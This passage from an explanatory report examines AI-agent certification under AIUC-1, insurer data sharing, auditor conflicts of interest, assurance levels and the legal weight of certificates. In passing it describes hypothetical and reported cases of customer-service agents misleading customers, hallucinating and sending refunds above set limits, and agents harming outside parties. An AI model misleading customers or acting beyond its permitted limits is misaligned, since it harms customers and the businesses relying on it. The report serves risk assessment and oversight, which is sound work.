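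Trout and colleagues warn that claims data can take a year or more to reach the people who set prices and write standards, and that much of it is out of date by then. They suggest that insurers require a structured incident report before settling a major claim.

### What insurers share in 2026

Anaesthesia shows what pooled claims can achieve. After malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, American insurers and anaesthetists began jointly analysing confidential claims and publishing safer practices, and insurers cut premiums by 15% to 25% for doctors who adopted them. Deaths fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s. Trout and colleagues call the project a major driver of the decline, though medicine also improved in other ways over those decades.

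In 2021, major cyber insurers formed a company called CyberAcuView to analyse their pooled data. AI has no equivalent yet, though Trout and colleagues want one, and some large brokers are building their own datasets. American antitrust law allows insurers to pool claims data, so the main obstacle is that each insurer hopes to gain an advantage from its own data. That advantage won't last long if AI data goes out of date within months.

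Governments have done little to fill the gap. The EU's AI Act has rules on reporting serious incidents, but much of that information will go only to regulators. The American government planned a centre to share information about AI threats to critical infrastructure, but the plan appeared to have stalled by mid-2026, and the centre would have covered few business agents. Trout and colleagues propose a voluntary, anonymous database at NIST, modelled on the system through which pilots report near misses to NASA.

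Public databases show that reported AI incidents are increasing, but they reveal little about insured losses. The MIT AI Risk Initiative counted 179 incidents in 2023 and 453 in 2025, according to IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (2026), which covers a report by the insurer Allianz Commercial. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that misinformation is the most common type of incident and intellectual property the most common subject of lawsuits. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which businesses that deploy AI rarely appear. These businesses are the most likely to buy cover for a customer-service agent.

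Insurers can't easily find AI-related losses in their own files. Allianz is already tracking AI-related claims worth millions of euros, but it says that AI's part in a loss can be hard to identify and that insurers may record the loss under cyber, product liability, directors' liability or crime. Adding fields to the claim form for the agent, its model version and the number of conversations it handles would be a cheap first step. An insurer could then calculate the number of claims per conversation. If it also recorded the agent's latest test score, it could begin to check whether agents that do better in tests have fewer claims.

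## Judging how much a certificate is worth

No insurer can yet show that agents with better test scores have fewer claims. Until one can, a buyer has to judge a certificate partly by whether the people behind it had reason to be strict. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificate and sells insurance for agents that pass. The vendor chooses its auditor and pays for the work.

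### One company in five roles

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser calls this chain of incentives the scheme's most consequential issue. He cites the security researcher Zack Korman, who argues that the chain creates conflicts of interest at every step.

If AIUC's testers are strict with the furniture retailer's agent, the agent's vendor may need months of repairs or may give up. AIUC would then earn its certification fee, and any commission on a policy, late or never. The auditor is the outsider best placed to notice weak tests, but it hopes the vendor will hire it again next year and needs AIUC's accreditation to do this work at all.

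Zeltser's closest precedent is credit ratings. Before 2008, banks that packaged mortgages into securities paid agencies such as Moody's to rate them. An agency that gave low ratings risked losing the next deal to a competitor. This helped to inflate the ratings, and investors who had relied on them lost heavily when homeowners stopped paying. TBPN Digest reports that AIUC itself modelled its standard partly on Moody's ratings.

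AIUC has an advantage over the rating agencies because only it issues AIUC-1 certificates. A bank could take its business to another agency, but a vendor can't get the same certificate from a rival. AIUC may lose this advantage if NIST or ISO publishes a competing standard for agents, which Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* describes as likely. Vendors can already shop among auditors, and Zeltser warns that promises of "fast and easy" audits have damaged the credibility of SOC 2.

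The auditors are aware of the problem. Schellman says it works only as an independent assessor and never as a consultant. But the announcement of its partnership with AIUC (Schellman, 2026) shows that it also sells SOC reports, ISO certifications and AI red teaming, so it may hope to win other work from the vendors it assesses. The announcement also lists "certification guidance" among its tasks. This may only mean explaining the process, and a buyer can ask what it covers.

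Roles also overlap among the certified companies. Fieldguide sells software to audit firms, and its platform supports AIUC-1 audits. Schellman audited Fieldguide's own agents for the certificate, and Schellman's chief executive was then quoted in Fieldguide's press release praising the rigour of the testing. These overlaps mean that praise from an auditor adds little to the audit report, but they do not show that anyone relaxed the standard.

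### What AIUC loses when a certified agent fails

AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC would lose money directly if certified agents caused losses. Rating agencies had no such stake in the bonds they rated. The strength of this reply depends on how much AIUC would lose.

According to Mindgard, which sells AI testing software, AIUC is a managing general agent and not a licensed insurer, so a partner pays the claims. Media reports name Beazley as one partner. AIUC keeps a commission on each premium and may also receive an extra payment, called a contingent commission, when claims are low.

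An invented example shows how a managing general agent and an insurer would share the cost of bad tests. The managing general agent sells 100 policies at $200,000 each and keeps 15% of the premiums and a fifth of any profit. The insurer has $2 million of its own costs.

| | Claims as forecast | Claims twice the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Premiums | $20 million | $20 million |
| Claims | $12 million | $24 million |
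| Managing general agent's commission | $3 million | $3 million |
| Managing general agent's share of profit | $0.6 million | $0 |
| Insurer's result | $2.4 million profit | $9 million loss |

If lenient tests double the claims, the managing general agent that ran them bears $0.6 million of the extra cost, or 5%, and the insurer bears the other $11.4 million. If leniency also brought in ten more customers, each worth $30,000 in commission and perhaps $50,000 in certification fees, the firm would gain $200,000 overall that year.

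The firm would probably regret this later. An insurer that has lost $9 million can end the arrangement, costing the firm its $3 million a year, and other insurers would be wary of taking its place. AIUC also depends on its reputation, since a certificate that insurers distrust is hard to sell. So the reply is sound in the long run, provided the losses appear soon enough and the insurer can trace them to poor testing.

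Claims can be slow to arrive, and even the small Air Canada case took more than a year to reach a ruling. Suppose a vendor gets its certificate in March 2027, its agent misleads customers that November, they sue in 2028 and the insurer settles in late 2029. By then AIUC could have renewed the certificate twice and collected three years of commission. ElevenLabs bought what AIUC calls the first policy of its kind only in February 2026, so the incentive has had little time to take effect.

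Profit sharing works worst for rare disasters. In the earlier example of 1,000 policies with one shared fault, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100. In each of those years, a managing general agent with a share of the profit would earn that share in full, however badly it had judged the fault. An insurer can correct for this by making the firm carry part of every loss, or by holding back its share of the profit for several years. An underwriter deciding whether to rely on AIUC's tests should ask whether AIUC's contracts include either term.

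The reply also has gaps. Vendors can buy the certificate without the insurance, and AIUC loses no commission when an uninsured agent fails. The auditor's fee doesn't depend on claims.

Brundage and colleagues, whose paper on audits of AI developers has more than 40 authors, including two AIUC staff, list other ways to pay for audits: payment by insurers, a pool run by a regulator, fees from corporate users and a levy on the industry. They note that insurers are natural employers of auditors because they need accurate estimates of risk. But evidence on the alternatives is limited, and the paper recommends none of them. For agents, the simplest version would be for the insurer that pays the claims to choose and pay the tester. Vendors would still bear the cost through their premiums, but they could no longer reward a lenient tester with repeat business.

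### Whether the accountants change this

The AICPA's arrangement with AIUC in October 2026 brings in accountants, whose profession has its own rules on independence. Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*, which makes the profession's case for this work, points out that accountants need a licence and that the licensing rules require objectivity. An accountant who signs a careless report can lose that licence, a personal risk that AIUC's accreditation alone doesn't create.

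But accountants' clients pay them too, so the arrangement regulates that conflict without removing it. On 4 November, two weeks after the announcement, Sensiba said it had gained full accreditation. To earn it, the firm had audited Cresta, a maker of customer-service AI, while AIUC watched. AIUC keeps its main roles, since Sensiba still describes it in its announcement as the accrediting body and says that it conducts the technical evaluations.

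AIUC would be more independent if somebody else ran the tests or checked a sample of them. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" to oversee the firms that audit the largest AI developers, modelled on the body that oversees American companies' financial auditors. It could withdraw an auditing firm's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Each year, a similar body for agents could choose a few vendors, rerun 200 of AIUC's tests for each, and publish how often the results agreed. Buyers would learn more about AIUC's testing from those results than from another well-known auditor's name on the certificate.

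### Underwriters Laboratories

Insurers have paid for safety testing before, with good results. Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-testing organisation now called UL, began in 1894 with insurers' money, when electric wiring was new and often caused fires. If the laboratory approved an unsafe product, the insurers funding it had to pay for the fire damage. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that the laboratory earned its authority in the decades when it answered to those insurers.

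Trout gives other examples. Fire insurers in eighteenth-century Philadelphia encouraged people to build in brick, and car insurers funded crash ratings and lobbied for airbags. Deaths per mile driven in the United States fell by 90% over the twentieth century, though better roads and emergency medicine also helped.

This history supports AIUC's idea that insurers benefit from good tests and can make companies take them seriously. It gives less support to AIUC's structure, because UL's early funders bore the losses from its mistakes themselves, while AIUC's insurance partners bear most of the losses from AIUC's mistakes. An insurer such as Beazley would be closer to the early model if it commissioned the tests directly.

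Insurers also got better feedback on electrical goods than they get on AI agents. An approved switch stayed the same for years, and after a fire the insurer could send someone to inspect the wiring. A vendor may replace an agent's foundation model several times before the insurer settles a single claim.

Today manufacturers pay UL for its tests, which looks like the conflict of interest that worries AIUC's critics. AI Frontiers argues that the arrangement still works because people who buy a toaster are usually the ones it might burn, so they want it tested seriously. This argument partly applies to the retailer. It buys the agent and would bear $540,000 of the $600,000 loss on the sofas, so it has good reason to prefer a vendor with a strict certificate.

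The argument fails when the agent harms someone who had no part in the purchase. Hugging Face didn't choose OpenAI's agents or their test environment, and could not have demanded a better environment. A buyer may also care less about harm to outsiders until it is sued. Testing that vendors pay for is therefore easier to trust for wrong refunds than for attacks on outsiders.

### Whether cyber insurance made companies safer

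Cyber insurance is a harder precedent for AIUC because the technology it covers, like AI, changes quickly, and the evidence is mixed. On the favourable side, Trout reports that cyber insurers used to rely on long, self-reported annual questionnaires, but many now scan policyholders' systems continuously for weaknesses. Insurers have also agreed to require certain safeguards, such as multi-factor authentication, so that a stolen password isn't enough to log in, and software that monitors company computers for signs of attack. The German survey cited earlier is consistent with a benefit from insurance but doesn't prove one.

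Even Trout, who disputes Schwarcz and Wolff's pessimism about liability insurers, concedes a serious failing in cyber insurance. After some break-ins, the insurer provided lawyers who stopped the outside investigators from sharing their findings with the policyholder, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. This reduced the company's legal risk but kept it from learning how the attackers got in.

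Cyber insurers' profits don't settle the dispute because, as Trout acknowledges, crude measures such as company size work well enough across many policyholders. An insurer can also improve its results by raising prices, excluding losses or turning away weak applicants, none of which makes computers more secure. Trout works at AIUC, but he completed the underlying research before he joined, and AIUC did not fund it.

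Most of the successes that Trout names are controls that an insurer can check with a yes or no, such as whether multi-factor authentication is on. The equivalents for an agent are a payment system that rejects refunds above $500, or separate databases for development and live use. Cyber insurance therefore gives some reason to trust a certificate as proof that a vendor has basic safeguards, but much less reason to trust it as a measure of how often an agent will mislead customers, because cyber insurers never solved that kind of problem.

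Law also helped. Trout says that rules requiring companies to disclose break-ins made it harder for insurers and policyholders to hide them and turned their attention to preventing harm.

### How much assurance an audit gives

A three-year audit can support much stronger conclusions than a three-week audit of the same company, even if both auditors are honest. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show these differences. The levels apply to audits of frontier developers such as OpenAI, and the cost estimates are rough.

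| Level | Time and access | What it can find | What it can miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of the system from outside and some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the system's internals, decision records and staff interviews | Negligence; test results that the company picked because they looked good | Faults in parts that the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
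| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models, staff and major decisions | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; checks on hardware and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

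According to the paper, AAL-1 was already achievable in January 2026, and AAL-2 would be achievable within months. The other two might be achievable in 2027 if companies and governments invested soon.

By these criteria, an AIUC-1 certificate comes closest to AAL-1. The work takes four to ten weeks, covers one agent or product, and relies on the vendor's documents for most requirements. AIUC-1 goes further than AAL-1 in that testers return every quarter and the auditor examines code, settings and logs from the live system. But an AAL-2 auditor would also repeat a sample of the vendor's tests to check that the vendor ran them as described, and interview staff to find out whether they follow the written procedures. The published AIUC-1 process doesn't require the auditor to do either.

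If a vendor rents its foundation model, it can't show an AIUC-1 tester the model's internals or switch off the provider's filters, even if it hides nothing. An auditor of the provider could ask for both.

More testing alone would not raise a certificate to AAL-3, because at that level Brundage and colleagues require someone other than the audited company to pay the auditor. A vendor that paid for its own tests would fall short even if it ordered 50,000 instead of 5,000.

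A limited audit can still be useful. An AAL-3 audit would cost far too much for an agent that sells sofas, and the paper says lower levels suit cases where errors do less harm. The danger is mistaking a limited audit for a strong one. The paper's sample conclusion for AAL-1 gives the length of the evaluation and the type of access, then states only that the auditors found no evidence of a particular ability. A similar statement for the retailer's agent might read: "In four weeks of testing in English, on the model version of 3 May, we found no case in which the agent sent a refund above $500." This promises little, but a buyer can see exactly what it covers, whereas "AIUC-1 certified" on a website gives none of those details.

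### What a certificate is worth in court

After a loss, the vendor or the retailer may want to use the certificate as a defence. In an American negligence case, the court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care. Following an industry standard is evidence that it did, but it isn't conclusive, because an entire industry can be careless.

The classic case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm off the Atlantic coast. They had no working radios, so they missed the weather warnings that might have kept them in port. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, so the owner could argue that it had followed common practice. The appeals court still held the owner liable because radios were cheap and plainly needed.

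In the sofa case, the certificate would show that testers had checked the agent for hallucinations in May. The customers' lawyer would reply that the testers had checked the old model and that the filter had been off for two weeks when the agent misled the customers. A jury could accept that the May tests were careful and still find the vendor negligent for failing to notice the broken filter.

The report behind a certificate can also help someone suing the vendor. If it lists the agent's false promises about returns as an unresolved failure, and the vendor missed its own deadline for fixing them, a lawyer can prove that the vendor knew about the problem. Vendors may respond by asking testers to put less in writing, as some companies did after cyber attacks, so a buyer should treat a vague report as a warning even when the certificate is valid.

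Where the law imposes liability without fault, taking care is no defence, so a certificate can't be one either. Trout favours such a rule for certain catastrophes caused by foundation models. He argues that insurers would then work to prevent harm instead of disputing blame. He cites the precedent of workers' compensation, under which American states made employers liable for workplace injuries in the 1910s. Injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945 as insurers' engineers worked with factories and machinery improved. Under such a rule, test results would still affect the premium.

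Legislators can also give certification more legal weight than courts do. Some proposals would have the state set safety outcomes and license private bodies that compete to certify AI developers against them. AI Frontiers objects that developers would then choose who certifies them. It would instead require developers to carry liability insurance, so that insurers risk their own capital on each judgement.

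California's SB 813 was a bill of this kind. Its early 2025 version would have given developers certified by a state-approved body some protection against lawsuits over injury and property damage. AB 1405, signed in September 2026, concerns AI auditors. The 2025 version would have required them to enrol with a state agency, which would also take reports of misconduct. Both measures changed in the legislature, so what a certificate gains from them depends on the final wording. The points to check are whether certification shifts the burden of proof, whether the rules cover companies that build agents on somebody else's model, and whether a private certificate such as AIUC-1 counts without state approval.

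### Reading a certificate

AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that a record of assurance could identify the configuration and criteria the assessor used, the date and scope of testing, any open findings and the changes that require a new assessment. It also suggested including the system's current status, such as approved, restricted or suspended. A buyer can reasonably ask an AIUC-1 vendor for the same information. The table lists these items as questions, along with others that matter to an insurer.

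| Question | An answer that should reassure | An answer that should worry |
|---|---|---|
| **Scope:** Which agent, tools, data and languages did the testers examine? | A list that matches the buyer's own setup line by line | "Our AI platform", or a product the buyer won't use |
| **Model version:** Which foundation model did they test, and which one does the agent use now? | The same fixed version, with new tests before any switch | "Always the latest model" |
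| **Test date:** When did the last quarterly test take place, and what has changed since? | Less than three months ago, with a dated list of changes | Only the date on the annual certificate |
| **Failures found:** How many tests did the agent fail, and what still failed at the end? | Counts for each kind of harm, with results on new scenarios after the repairs | "It passed everything", with no record of the first round |
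| **Grader checks:** How often did the grader make mistakes? | Separate rates for missed failures and false alarms, from transcripts that people graded, including some passes | A model graded everything, or people read only the transcripts it flagged |
| **Exclusions:** Which optional safeguards did the vendor skip, and which losses does the policy leave out? | A short list that doesn't include the buyer's main risk | No human approval of payments, or no cover for failures of the foundation model |
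| **Who ran the tests:** Who chose the testers, and what do they earn if the agent passes? | Named testers chosen by the insurer or buyer, with a flat fee | The vendor's own staff, or nobody can say |

Announcements seldom answer these questions in full. KPMG (2026), for instance, describes the firm as the first of the Big Four with a certified AI capability. The certificate covers one product, aIQ Capture, which underwent more than 900 technical tests. The announcement names the product clearly, but a client who remembers only the headline might assume that the certificate covers all the AI KPMG uses in its work for them.

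Sources disagree about who runs the tests. Mindgard's guide says the accredited auditor does, but Schellman and Sensiba, which are accredited auditors, both say AIUC does. So under the standard arrangement, no AIUC-1 certificate gets the reassuring answer in the last row. A buyer can partly make up for this by asking whether anyone outside AIUC has repeated a sample of the tests.

Zeltser also advises buyers to look closely at the evidence for the safety and society requirements, since a vendor can meet some of them with documents alone. He suggests asking for the latest quarterly test results, because the certificate itself reflects only the annual audit. Mindgard has found no published procedure for a vendor that fails a quarterly test, so a buyer should ask whether the certificate would lapse at once and whether the vendor would have to tell its customers.

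Some answers matter more than others. If the scope leaves out the tool that sends refunds, a perfect record on everything else gives the retailer no evidence about refunds. An old test date is less serious if the vendor can show that nothing has changed since. An underwriter can charge more for a high failure rate if the testers measured it properly, but has no sound way to price an agent if nobody checked the grader.

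Some vendors will refuse to share the report because it describes weaknesses that an attacker could use. This concern is fair, but a vendor can address it by sharing the report under a confidentiality agreement or by removing the details of each attack. If a vendor won't disclose even the number of failures for each kind of harm, the buyer should treat the certificate only as evidence of basic safeguards.

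The retailer can then run its own tests. Writing 200 questions about its returns policy might take an employee a few days, and running and grading them would cost about $40 at 20 cents each. Some of the questions should be written as if from polite customers who are sure they can return a made-to-measure sofa. If the agent answers all 200 correctly, its failure rate on questions like these is probably below 1.5%.
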